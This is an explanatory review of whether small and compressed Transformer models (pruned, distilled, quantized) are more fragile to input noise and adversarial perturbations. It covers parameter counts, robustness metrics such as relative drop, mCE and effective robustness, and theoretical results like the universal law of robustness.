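# Robustness of small and compressed Transformer models to input noise

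## What counts as a smaller Transformer, and what counts as input noise?

The Transformer is the type of neural network used in most current systems that process language and many that process images and speech. Engineers usually measure its size by its number of parameters, the values it learns in training. The largest models run in data centers. Engineers make smaller ones for phones, cars and medical instruments because these edge devices, which run the model locally, near the sensor or the user, have little memory and power. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Deep Learning Infrastructures for Embedded Computing Systems*, give two reasons for running models on such devices despite these limits: processing is quicker, and private data can stay on the device.

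Edge devices also tend to receive poor input. People mistype on small keyboards, cameras shake, and microphones pick up traffic. The question is whether removing parameters costs more on noisy input than on clean input. Suppose that a compressed model scores four points below the original on correctly spelled sentences. If it also scores four points below on misspelled ones, compression has made it weaker but arguably no more fragile. If the gap grows to ten points, compression has cost some robustness that the clean test did not reveal. (The verdict can also depend on the formula that turns such gaps into a single number.)

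"Smaller" and "noise" each have several meanings in the research literature, and some methods that reduce the computing resources a model needs remove no parameters.

### What a Transformer does and where its parameters are

A Transformer works on a list of tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. It is usually a small square patch in an image or a short slice of sound in audio. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length *d* is the model's width. For text, it looks up the vector in a table with one row per vocabulary entry, then adds numbers that encode the token's position.

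The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention, in the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), moves information between tokens. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of one token's query with every token's key, divides the results by the square root of the key's length, and converts them into positive fractions that add up to one (the conversion is the softmax function). The token's new vector is the sum of all the values, weighted by these fractions:

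Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, and a fourth matrix combines the results. The feed-forward part then processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that widens it, typically fourfold, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix that narrows it back to *d*.

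Many papers confusingly call the fractions "attention weights", although they are not parameters. The model computes them anew for every input. An input of *n* tokens produces *n*² of them per head, while the four attention matrices have 4*d*² entries regardless of input length.

BERT, a Google language model that researchers have often shrunk, is a convenient example. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reports that the base version has 12 layers, a width of 768, 12 heads per layer, a feed-forward width of 3,072 and 110 million parameters in total. Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used software library for Transformers, lists default settings in its *BERT* documentation that allow an exact count: 30,522 vocabulary entries, 512 positions, and two segment types that mark whether a token belongs to the first or the second sentence. *Linear algebra with transformers* (2021) gives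 the formula 12*d*² + 13*d* for the number of parameters in a layer of this shape, where *d* is the width. Attention accounts for 4*d*², the feed-forward part for 8*d*², and biases and normalization for the rest. At *d* = 768, each layer has 7,087,872 parameters.

| Part of BERT-base | Calculation | Parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding tables and their normalization | (30,522 + 512 + 2) × 768 + 2 × 768 | 23,837,184 | 21.8% |
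| Attention, 12 layers | 12 × (4 × 768² + 4 × 768) | 28,348,416 | 25.9% |
| Feed-forward, 12 layers | 12 × (8 × 768² + 5 × 768) | 56,669,184 | 51.8% |
| Normalization, 12 layers | 12 × 4 × 768 | 36,864 | under 0.1% |
| Final pooling layer | 768² + 768 | 590,592 | 0.5% |
| Total | | 109,482,240 | |

*Introduction to Transformers* (2023) describes the feed-forward part as dominating the parameter count. In BERT-base, it holds two-thirds of each layer's parameters but just over half of the whole model's, because the vocabulary table is so large. Removing layers doesn't shrink that table, so its share of the parameters grows with each layer removed.

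A model's memory use is roughly proportional to its parameter count, as *TwIST* (2025) notes, and the number format sets the bytes per parameter. At 32 bits, or four bytes, 109.5 million parameters take 438 megabytes. They take 109 megabytes at 8 bits and 55 megabytes at 4 bits. In practice, quantized files are slightly larger because they also store scaling factors, and running a model takes more memory for intermediate results. Training with Adam, a common training algorithm, takes about four times the model's size according to *TwIST*, or about 1.75 gigabytes for the 32-bit model.

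### Ways of making a Transformer smaller or cheaper

The most direct way to make a smaller Transformer is to build it with fewer layers or narrower vectors before training. Halving the number of layers halves their total parameters, while halving the vector width *d* cuts each layer's parameters to about a quarter, because the count grows with *d*². *EmbBERT* (2025) presents an extreme case, a Transformer for devices with under 2 megabytes of memory, enough for fewer than two million parameters at 8 bits each. Because a model built small is trained separately, comparing it with a large one mixes the effect of size with the effect of training.

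Pruning removes parts of a trained model. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, usually those closest to zero, and further training then recovers part of the lost accuracy. This leaves fewer nonzero weights, but the matrices keep their shape, and a zero takes up as many bytes in an ordinary file as any other number. *MI-to-Mid Distilled Compression (M2M-DC)* (2025) points out that such models often need custom software or specialized hardware to run faster. A model with 90% of its weights pruned may therefore be no smaller or faster on a phone.

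Structured pruning removes whole heads, channels or layers. This actually lowers the parameter count and leaves a regular architecture that common hardware can run efficiently, as *Frugal Machine Learning for Energy-efficient, and Resource-aware Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) found that a few specialized heads contribute most to the model's performance and that the others can be removed. But each head in BERT-base has only 196,800 parameters, so removing half of the 144 heads cuts the model's size by just 13%, while removing six of the twelve layers cuts it by 39%. Layers also differ in importance. *AutoCompress* (2026) reports that in small Transformers the first layer is, by its own measure, about 60 times as important to the task as the others.

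Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities for all possible answers, usually softened by dividing the teacher's raw scores by a number called the temperature. For example, raw scores of 4, 2 and 0 for three answers become probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% without softening. At a temperature of 2, the value that *AutoCompress* uses, they become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, which gives the student a much clearer signal about which wrong answer came closest to being right.

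A distilled model has fewer parameters because somebody chose a smaller student, not because distillation removes any. The best-known student is DistilBERT, which according to *AutoCompress* retains 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters. The 97% figure is for standard, clean benchmarks. *Lightweight Transformer Architectures for Edge Devices in Real-Time Applications* (Samson, 2026) lists DistilBERT at six layers and 66 million parameters, close to the 67 million estimated in the table above for removing six layers. It also lists MobileBERT at 25.3 million parameters and the four-layer TinyBERT at 14.5 million.

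Quantization keeps every parameter but stores it less precisely, rounding each weight to the nearest permitted value. Eight bits can represent 256 different values and four bits only 16. If the weights in a matrix lie between −1 and 1 and the permitted values are evenly spaced, neighboring values are about 0.008 apart at 8 bits and 0.13 apart at 4 bits. Engineers can quantize a finished model (post-training quantization) or imitate the rounding during training so that the model adapts to it (quantization-aware training). *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) says that quantization-aware training can substantially reduce the loss of accuracy. Because the parameter count stays at 109 million, a plot of robustness against parameter count won't show the effect of quantization.

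Token reduction also leaves the parameters unchanged. *Token Reduction Should Go Beyond Efficiency in Generative Models* (2025) defines it as any operation that compresses *N* tokens to a smaller number *M* by removing or consolidating them. The computation needed for attention between tokens then falls from the order of *N*² to *M*². For inputs of ordinary size, total computation falls less sharply. In a vision Transformer as wide as BERT-base that cuts an image into 196 patches, the quadratic part accounts for only about 4% of a layer's multiplications, so halving the tokens reduces computation by about half rather than three-quarters. The method discards part of the input, and noise in that input can influence which tokens it removes.

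Engineers often combine these methods. DistilBERT has only 40% fewer parameters than the original BERT, but at 8 bits it takes about 66 megabytes, less than a sixth of the 438 that the original takes at 32 bits. If such a model is fragile, the final score alone is not enough to tell which step was responsible.

### Kinds of disturbance

Input noise is any unplanned disturbance of what the model receives, such as a phone user typing "battrey" for "battery". BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, and a word missing from it is split into shorter pieces, so two swapped letters can replace one familiar vector with several unrelated ones. BERT's training does include some disturbance. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the token positions for the model to predict and put a random token in a tenth of these. But this replaces whole tokens rather than changing letters within a word, as a typing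 error does.

The standard example of image noise is the grain in a photograph taken in dim light. Researchers imitate it by adding a random number, drawn from a bell curve, to each pixel. The numbers don't depend on what the picture shows or which model will process it. Such noise is easy to produce and to analyze mathematically, but photographs can be degraded in many other ways. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) therefore introduced ImageNet-C, a test set with 15 common types of noise, blur, weather and digital artifacts, each at five severities. Most have a physical cause. Motion blur appears when the camera moves quickly, and impulse noise, a scatter of wrongly colored pixels, can come from bit errors. Software generates all 15 corruptions, so they only approximate what a camera would record under real conditions.

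In audio, the typical example of input noise is a voice command spoken over street noise, background chatter or wind. Hendrycks and Dietterich say that speech researchers pay more attention to such sounds than to deliberate attacks, because the sounds are always present and the problem is unsolved.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input that someone has deliberately chosen because it causes an error. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a model's average accuracy over disturbances, weighted by how often they occur in the world, and adversarial robustness as its accuracy under the worst disturbance within a small size limit. An attacker searches for that worst case, often with full knowledge of the model, whereas natural disturbances such as rain are not chosen to cause errors.

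Distribution shift is a systematic difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on, with or without noise. For example, applying a model trained on film reviews to medical notes involves a shift even if every note is perfectly spelled. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) classes changes in lighting and weather as distribution shift and treats noise from damaged sensors separately, whereas *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) counts fog, blur and Gaussian noise as distribution shift. It is therefore safer to check what the researchers did to the data than to rely on a study's label.

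Noise can also occur in the model rather than the input, as with rounding errors from quantization or fluctuating currents in analog chips. "Robust to noise" may mean that a model tolerates errors in its own weights, but such a model may still fail on a blurred image.

### Why a result about one disturbance does not settle another

Geometry explains why random noise must be larger than an attack to change a classifier's label. If the boundary between two labels is flat and lies at distance *r* from an image, an attacker can reach it with a change of size *r* by moving the image straight toward it. In a space of *D* dimensions (one for each number in the input), only about 1/√*D* of a random change's length is in that direction, so random noise must be about √*D* times larger than the attack. For a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, *D* is 150,528 and the factor is about 388.

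Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a version of this for curved boundaries that do not bend too much, and found that the estimates fitted the deep networks they tested. An earlier linear example with 2,500 dimensions, in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), gave a factor of at least 15, which is consistent with √2,500 = 50. Fawzi and colleagues also studied an intermediate case in which the attacker may use only a randomly chosen 1% of the dimensions. The factor then drops to 10, so noise that is mostly random but slightly adversarial is still dangerous.

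Suppose compression halves *r*. Under this theory, the model then tolerates half as much of either disturbance, but its scores on the two may not fall equally. An attacker with a budget close to *r* will succeed far more often, while ordinary sensor noise may still be well below the new threshold and change no labels. Researchers testing attacks would therefore correctly find the compressed model fragile, while those testing random noise would correctly find it sound. The theory also does not cover blur and fog, which change an image in an organized way that depends on its content.

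Experiments show the same kind of split between natural corruptions and attacks. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) defines robustness to include noise, attacks and shifts together, but in the studies it reviews, vision Transformers often cope better with natural corruptions than convolutional networks (the older standard design for images) and are about as vulnerable to attacks. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) tests corruptions and attacks separately because a feature that a tiny adversarial change can overturn is not necessarily brittle under other shifts. The two are still related, since Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defense designed against attacks also made a network's predictions substantially more stable under everyday perturbations.

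Results can differ even among the common corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested SqueezeNet, a convolutional network designed to match the older AlexNet with fewer parameters. On clean images, SqueezeNet had a slightly lower error rate, 41.8% against AlexNet's 43.5%. It made 3% fewer errors than AlexNet on foggy images but 34% more on JPEG-compressed images. Neither network is a Transformer, and the two differ in more than size, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of having fewer parameters.

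## How is fragility measured, and can the measure change the answer?

Researchers measure a model's fragility to noise by comparing its clean score, on undisturbed input, with its noisy score, on the same input with noise added. They use several formulas for this comparison, and the choice of formula can change which of two models looks more fragile.

In an invented example, a large model answers 60% of the questions in a four-option test correctly, and 50% once the testers add typing errors. A compressed version falls from 40% to 32%. Which model copes worse with the errors?

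### Drops within one model

The large model scores 60 on the clean test and 50 on the noisy one, while the small model scores 40 and 32, so the large model's lead shrinks from 20 points to 18. The absolute drop, the clean score minus the noisy score, is 10 points for the large model and 8 for the small one, which makes the small model look more robust. The relative drop, which is the absolute drop divided by the clean score, reverses the order, with 16.7% for the large model and 20% for the small one. Benchmarks still use the relative drop. For example, *BRUCE* (2026), which tests models on scientific questions about images, computes it as one minus the ratio of perturbed to clean accuracy.

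Neither formula corrects for guessing. Random guessing scores 25% on a four-option test, so the small model started only 15 points above chance and fell to 7, losing 53% of its above-chance accuracy. The large model fell from 35 points above chance to 25, a loss of 29%.

The right floor may be higher than the score from random guessing. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about images, also tests each model with the image removed, because the wording of a question can reveal the answer. If both invented models scored 30% without the image, the losses would be 80% and 33%.

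The comparison changes again when researchers count errors instead of correct answers. The large model's errors rise from 40% to 50%, a relative increase of 25%, while the small model's rise from 60% to 68%, a relative increase of 13%. Either model can therefore look more robust by "relative degradation", depending on whether researchers divide by the starting score or the starting error rate.

| Measure (C = clean score, N = noisy score) | Large model | Small model | Looks more robust |
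|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy score, N | 50% | 32% | Large |
| Absolute drop, C − N | 10 points | 8 points | Small |
| Relative drop, (C − N) / C | 16.7% | 20% | Large |
| Relative drop above chance, (C − N) / (C − 25) | 28.6% | 53.3% | Large |
| Relative rise in errors, (C − N) / (100 − C) | 25% | 13.3% | Small |

### Measures that compare a compressed model with its original

Excess loss is the gap between the two models on noisy input minus their gap on clean input:

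Excess loss = (N_large − N_small) − (C_large − C_small)

A positive value means that compression lowers the score by more points on noisy input than on clean input. Here it is 18 − 20 = −2. Rearranging the terms gives the small model's absolute drop minus the large model's, so excess loss shares the weakness of absolute drops when the clean scores are far apart. *Lost in Pruning* (2021) uses the same quantity, computed from errors, to compare pruned and unpruned networks on shifted data. The value grew for most of its networks as pruning removed more weights.

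*Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) uses the relative bias ratio for compressed versions of BERT. This ratio divides the compressed model's relative drop by the original's, so a value above one means the compressed model is more fragile. In the example, it is 20 / 16.7 = 1.2. *Smaller = Weaker?* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduced the relative robustness score for quantized models that write code. This score divides the original's absolute drop by the quantized model's, so a value above one means the quantized model is more robust. If the small model in the example were quantized, its score would be 10 / 8 = 1.25, and the two measures would lead to opposite conclusions from the same four scores.

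The robustness score is meant to account for different clean scores, but it uses only the two drops. It also becomes unstable when the drops are small. If the original model loses 3.5 points and the quantized model loses 0.5, the score is 7, although the drops differ by only 3 points. If one of the models improves under noise, the score becomes negative.

The term "relative robustness" adds to the confusion because papers define it differently. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of object detectors on noisy images, defines it as one minus the relative drop, which gives 83% and 80% in the example. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the difference between two models' scores on the shifted data, which would be −18 points for the small model.

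### Mean corruption error

Studies of image corruptions often report the mean corruption error (mCE) that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced with ImageNet-C. For each type of corruption, they add up a model's error rates at the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet:

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

The mean corruption error (mCE) divides a model's error rate on each of 15 corruptions by AlexNet's, then averages the ratios and expresses the result as a percentage. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower scores are better. Dividing by AlexNet's error rate adjusts for how difficult each corruption is. AlexNet misclassifies 56.5% of images when only the brightness changes and 92.3% under impulse noise.

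Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any model can serve as the reference, but the choice affects what mCE can show. In *CrowdCC*, Hasan and Peng (2026) tested 26 crowd-counting models, most of them convolutional, at three levels of numerical precision on 23 simulated corruptions. Their reference network always runs at the same precision as the model they are scoring, so if quantization made every network, including the reference, more fragile by the same proportion, mCE would not change. They therefore also report how much each model's relative degradation changes between full and reduced precision.

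Because mCE counts all errors on corrupted images, a model can improve it by being more accurate on clean ones. Relative mCE first subtracts clean error from corrupted error, for both the model and AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate convolutional network, has an mCE of 76.7 but a relative mCE of 105.0. It makes far fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images but loses slightly more accuracy when the corruption is added. They concluded that ResNet-50's gains in corruption robustness over AlexNet came mostly from higher overall accuracy.

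The invented models show the same pattern. With the large model as the reference, the small model's corruption error is 68 / 50, or 136%, and its relative corruption error is 8 / 10, or 80%.

### Clean accuracy as a confound

Taori and colleagues give an example of their own, in which one model falls from 80% to 75% on shifted data and another from 90% to 76%. The second has the better score on the shifted data but loses almost three times as many points. They call clean accuracy a confounder, a third factor that distorts a comparison, and deal with it by asking what shifted score a model's clean score would lead one to expect. They fit a trend line to 78 standard image classifiers and define effective robustness as a model's distance above or below it:

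Effective robustness = N − β(C)

where β(C) is the noisy score that the trend predicts for a clean score of C. The fit uses the logit of each accuracy, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On that scale the trend is close to a straight line for many datasets and designs, as *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) notes. If such a line had a slope of one and passed through the large model of the example, it would predict 30.8% for the small model, whose actual 32% would be slightly better than expected. A different slope would change the verdict, so two models are not enough to settle it.

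A model can have high effective robustness and still be a worse choice. Taori and colleagues took networks hardened against attacks and tested them on small natural changes between neighboring video frames. On one set of videos, these networks scored on average 6.7 points above the trend, but the hardened versions of ResNet-50 scored on average 8.5 points lower on the changed frames than the ordinary version.

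Dividing by the clean score doesn't remove the confound either. *Robust Onion* reports that its relative measure rises roughly in line with accuracy, even though it describes the measure as independent of absolute performance. The problem can be worse when the clean score measures error. In Hasan and Peng's study, the median model miscounts by about 8 people on one set of clean photographs and by about 63 on another, so miscounting four more people is a 50% degradation on the first set and 6% on the second.

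Comparing models with similar clean scores helps, but the result depends heavily on which models are compared. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a CondenseNet (clean error 26.3%, mCE 80.8), a convolutional network made small partly by pruning. It looks more fragile than DenseNet-121 (25.6% and 73.4) but slightly less fragile than one version of the much larger VGG-19 (25.8% and 81.6).

### Scores near chance and averages over severities

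When robustness is measured by the drop in performance between two sets of data, a model that performs very poorly on both counts as robust because it is consistent. The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) explicitly accepts this. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) contains a real case. The training method IGA has practically no drop because it scores between 10.7% and 12.3% at every degree of distribution shift, which is about what other methods score under the largest shifts.

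Small models fall to chance accuracy sooner, which can make them look robust under heavy noise because their scores can't fall much further. Scores near chance can also distort ratios. In Du and colleagues' results, the bias ratio for one task improves slightly at the heaviest pruning, although both underlying scores get worse, because the score on the harder test is already close to guessing. The way a test set is built can also leave weaker models near chance. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, and Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 score near chance on it, so it can't be used to rank them by robustness.

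Averaging over severities hides where the losses occur. Suppose that the invented noisy scores of 50% and 32% are averages over five levels of typing errors:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, noisy score | 59 | 57 | 53 | 46 | 35 | 50 |
| Small model, noisy score | 37 | 35 | 33 | 29 | 26 | 32 |
| Large model, absolute drop | 1 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 25 | 10 |
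| Small model, absolute drop | 3 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 14 | 8 |

At the two mildest noise levels, which are probably the most common on a phone, the small model loses more points than the larger one. Its average loss is smaller only because its score has little room left to fall at the highest levels.

*VLM-RobustBench* reports several figures that guard against this: the largest drop in any of its 133 test conditions, the largest drop at low severity, and the share of conditions in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean score. The large model loses that much at three of the five levels above, and the small one at four. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), which tests models that combine text, video and sound, reports both average accuracy and accuracy on the worst variant of a question.

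### Luck, training and changed answers

A difference of two points may be due to chance. With 1,000 questions, each score in the example has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Excess loss combines four such scores, so its standard error would be about 3 points if the scores were independent. Using the same questions for all four usually reduces that error. An excess loss of −2 from a test of this size is no evidence that the small model is more robust.

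Training also adds variation because it starts from random weights and processes the examples in random order. A random seed fixes both, so results from one seed may not hold for another. The spread of results tends to be widest at moderate shifts, where performance is falling. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* reports 98.7% ± 0.3 for one method at the mildest shift, 40.6% ± 21.8 at a moderate one, and about 11% with little spread at the largest.

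Differences in training recipe are harder to account for. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) reports adversarial attacks on a base and a large vision Transformer. When the models were pretrained on a large image collection, the attack succeeded on 63.6% of images for the base model and 60.1% for the large one. When they were trained only on the smaller standard ImageNet set, it succeeded on 68.3% and 77.0%. So whether the larger model is more or less fragile depends on its training data. These rates include images that the models misclassified before the attack, but the reversal remains after allowing for that: the relative drops in accuracy are 60% and 55% with the larger collection, and 63% and 71% without it. Benz and colleagues concede that with publicly available models it is "nearly impossible to rule out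 all other factors".

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by compressing a model themselves, provided that they also give the original any extra data or rounds of training that the compressed model receives. Otherwise, the extra data or training may account for any change in robustness.

Noise can also change the correct answer. Seven of Hasan and Peng's 23 corruptions crop, warp or cover the picture, so some people are no longer visible. Hasan and Peng remove those people from the correct count, because otherwise a model would be penalized for counting only the visible people. In text, a typing error that turns "now" into "not" can likewise change the correct answer.

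### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

Many attacks follow the gradient, which shows how a tiny change in each input number would affect the model's error. A rounded value stays constant over a small range and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. If a quantized model rounds its intermediate results as well as its weights, a standard gradient attack may miss a harmful change that lies close by, making the model appear more robust than it is. Rounding only the weights doesn't cause this problem, because the output still varies smoothly with the input.

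One remedy is to compute the attack on the full-precision original and apply it to the quantized copy. Benz and colleagues found that attacks carry over well between similar models: perturbations designed for the large vision Transformer fooled the base version in 90.9% of cases. Another remedy is to use an attack that needs only the model's final decisions. But the type of attack affects the result even without quantization. In Benz and colleagues' tests, one gradient attack needed perturbations of almost equal size for the base and large Transformers (0.468 and 0.459), while a decision-based attack needed perturbations nearly twice as large for the large model as for the base (7.41 against 3.98).

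Missing gradients don't explain every surprising result. In *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) attacked BERT by replacing words and querying the model repeatedly, which requires no gradients. The original model was 8.1% accurate under attack, compared with 40.2% for a version quantized to 8 bits after training. Further training of the quantized version lowered its accuracy under attack to 7.1%. Xu and colleagues suggest that rounding had made the model fit its training data less closely. Rounding may also have made the attack's search less effective. Testing the quantized model on the replacements found for the original would help to tell these explanations apart. Subtracting the chance level from accuracy makes no sense for attacks, because they can push a model below it. Here the original's 8.1% is well below the 33% that guessing would yield on this three-way task.

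### Matching the measure to the question

Someone choosing a model for a device needs to know its score on the kind of noise the device will encounter. A small drop in score doesn't help the user if the model was poor to start with, and in the example the large model is better if it fits in memory. Where a single failure could be dangerous, the worst result at realistic severities matters more than the average. For separately trained models with different clean scores, effective robustness is the fairest comparison if there are enough similar models to fit a trend.

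To support the claim that compression makes a model brittle, the excess loss must be positive and larger than the variation between seeds and test samples. The claim is most convincing when the clean scores are close, because the formulas then tend to agree. If the compressed model in the example had fallen from 58% to 45%, its excess loss would be 3 points, and it would also look more fragile than the original by absolute drop, relative drop (with or without the chance correction) and relative rise in errors. With the example's actual clean scores of 60% and 40%, excess loss should be reported alongside the drop above chance. If the two measures disagree, as they do here, the scores alone don't show whether compression made the model more brittle.

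## Why might fewer parameters make a model more fragile, or less?

In theory, having fewer parameters could make a model more fragile or less. A smaller model may have to react more sharply to its input to fit the same data, and it may lose spare features that would have averaged out noise. But removing parameters can also remove a path by which noise reaches the output. The best-known theoretical result, a theorem about model size, concerns worst-case changes to the input rather than typing errors or sensor noise.

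### The universal law of robustness

Solving *n* equations usually takes *n* unknowns, so a model needs roughly *n* parameters to fit *n* training examples exactly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting them smoothly can take far more parameters. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that caused it. If the constant is 3, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3. A small constant therefore protects against small disturbances of every kind, including deliberate attacks.

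The theorem concerns a model with *p* parameters and *n* training examples of *d* numbers each, under three assumptions:

- The parameters are not astronomically large, and a small change in them changes the output only slightly.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function gives nearly the same output for almost all of them. Formally, the probability that a function with Lipschitz constant *L* deviates from its average by *t* or more is at most 2 exp(−*dt*² / 2*cL*²), where *c* is a constant. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property.
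- The labels are partly random, with a variance σ² that no model could predict from the input. This noise is in the training labels (an annotator's mistakes, for example), not in the input.

If the model's mean squared training error is lower than σ² by some amount ε, it has memorized part of the randomness. With high probability, and ignoring logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant is then at least of the order

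(ε / σ) √(nd / p)

A model needs about *nd* parameters to memorize smoothly, with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with *n* or *d*. This is *d* times as many as memorizing alone requires.

The proof first bounds the probability that a single function fits random labels of +1 and −1. Isoperimetry prevents a smooth function from being near +1 on a large share of inputs and near −1 on another large share, so one of the two sets must have a probability below about exp(−*d*/*L*²). To fit *n* examples with both labels well represented, many of the examples must fall in that rare set, which happens with probability at most about exp(−*nd*/*L*²). For a collection of *N* functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most *N* exp(−*nd*/*L*²). Rounding *p* parameters to a fine grid gives a collection with log *N* roughly equal to *p*. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless *p* is at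 least about *nd*/*L*², which rearranges to the bound.

Pruning and distillation lower *p*, which raises the bound. Removing 50% of the parameters multiplies the bound by √2, or 1.4, and removing 90% multiplies it by √10, or 3.2. DistilBERT, with 40% fewer parameters than BERT, has a bound 1.3 times as high. Starting from a large model doesn't avoid this increase. For a pruned network, the bound depends on the number of remaining weights instead of *p*, apart from a logarithmic factor that depends on the original size, and Bubeck and Sellke draw the same conclusion for distillation. Quantization leaves *p* unchanged but reduces the number of different models the weights can express. Going from 8 to 4 bits halves the logarithm of that number, so it can raise the bound by a factor of up to 1.4.

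### What the law leaves open

The law gives a minimum for the constant, and a trained model's constant may be far above it. Suppose the minimum is 2 for the original model and 6.3 after 90% pruning, while the original's actual constant is 50. The pruned model's constant could be 20 or 200 without violating the law.

Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness either. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, studied two simplified models that allow exact analysis. One is a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random initial weights. In the high-dimensional setting they analyze, its sensitivity grows at least as fast as the sixth root of the number of training examples, however many neurons it has. The other approximates a wide network near its starting weights. With a suitable activation function, its sensitivity matches the minimum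 the law allows. Two models with equal parameter counts can therefore differ greatly in robustness.

The law also applies only when training error falls below the noise level, and Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training at that level could avoid its conclusion. Large language models may avoid it even without stopping early because, according to *No Free Prune* (Kumar, Luo and Sellke, 2024), they see each training example only once and so don't memorize its noise. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that language models are large enough to reach almost zero training error. But the law depends on what a model has fitted, not on what it could fit, so the objection from *No Free Prune* holds for pretraining. It is weaker for a BERT classifier that passes several times over a small labeled data set.

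For input noise, the law's most serious limitation is that the Lipschitz constant measures only a function's steepest slope. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small. Such a function would have a large Lipschitz constant but would hardly react to random noise in a typical input. The law is therefore much more informative about attacks than about sensor noise. Transformers add a further difficulty because self-attention in general has no finite Lipschitz constant, as von Berg and colleagues point out, and a lower bound does not constrain a quantity that is already infinite.

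Even as a rough guide to size, the law depends on the data's effective dimension, which nobody knows exactly. For photographs, it is much lower than the number of pixels, because photographs don't fill the space of all possible pixel values. For MNIST, a set of 60,000 small images of handwritten digits, Bubeck and Sellke assume an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments, networks trained against attacks became robust at between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate 10 to 100 billion, well above the 100 million to 1 billion of the robustly trained networks of the time, though they call this comparison highly speculative.

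### Later versions of the law

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the assumption about the inputs and required only that they lie within a bounded region. The minimum then falls to the order of √(*n*/*p*), so roughly *n* parameters might be enough. Wu and colleagues say this fits the evidence better, since models with 10 to 100 million parameters can fit ImageNet robustly. The factors of 1.4 and 3.2 stay the same, because both bounds depend on *p* in the same way. The paper also proves a minimum of order *n*^(1/*d*) for models of any size. Ignoring constants, this is about 2.1 for MNIST at an effective dimension of 15 and 1.01 at its full 784 pixels.

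Kumar and colleagues revised how the law counts the parameters of pruned networks. The choice of which weights to keep, called the mask, can itself store information about the training data, so their effective parameter count adds the information the mask shares with the data to the number of remaining weights. At 90% pruning, a mask can carry at most 0.47 bits per original weight. If it carries that maximum and each remaining weight counts as 8 bits, the effective size falls by a factor of 6.3 rather than 10, and the bound rises by a factor of 2.5 rather than 3.2. A mask chosen before training, without looking at the data, adds nothing to the count. In experiments with small networks, those pruned during or after training memorized more noisy examples than equally sparse ones pruned before training. Kumar and colleagues measured capacity, not accuracy on disturbed input.

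Von Berg and colleagues proved a version that is closer to ordinary noise. They replace the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the model's label changes. For a classifier that fits noisy labels, this distance is at most of order √(*p*/*nd*), so halving *p* lowers the limit by a factor of 1.4, until it reaches a level that no longer depends on *p*. If the boundary between labels is nearly flat, as in the theory of Fawzi and colleagues, tolerance for random noise is proportional to the same distance. This version also covers quantized networks and needs no Lipschitz constant, which makes it better suited to Transformers. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the average distance grew with the width of the network. The experiments did not test compression, because the networks differed in width from the start.

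*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves that the law also holds for models with several outputs and for sequences in which each input depends on the previous one, such as successive sensor readings. The dependence on *n*, *d* and *p* stays the same. Bubeck and Sellke had to limit the size of the weights. Peter reports that *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes this limit for two-layer networks with piecewise-linear activations, though the resulting bound is weaker by one logarithmic factor.

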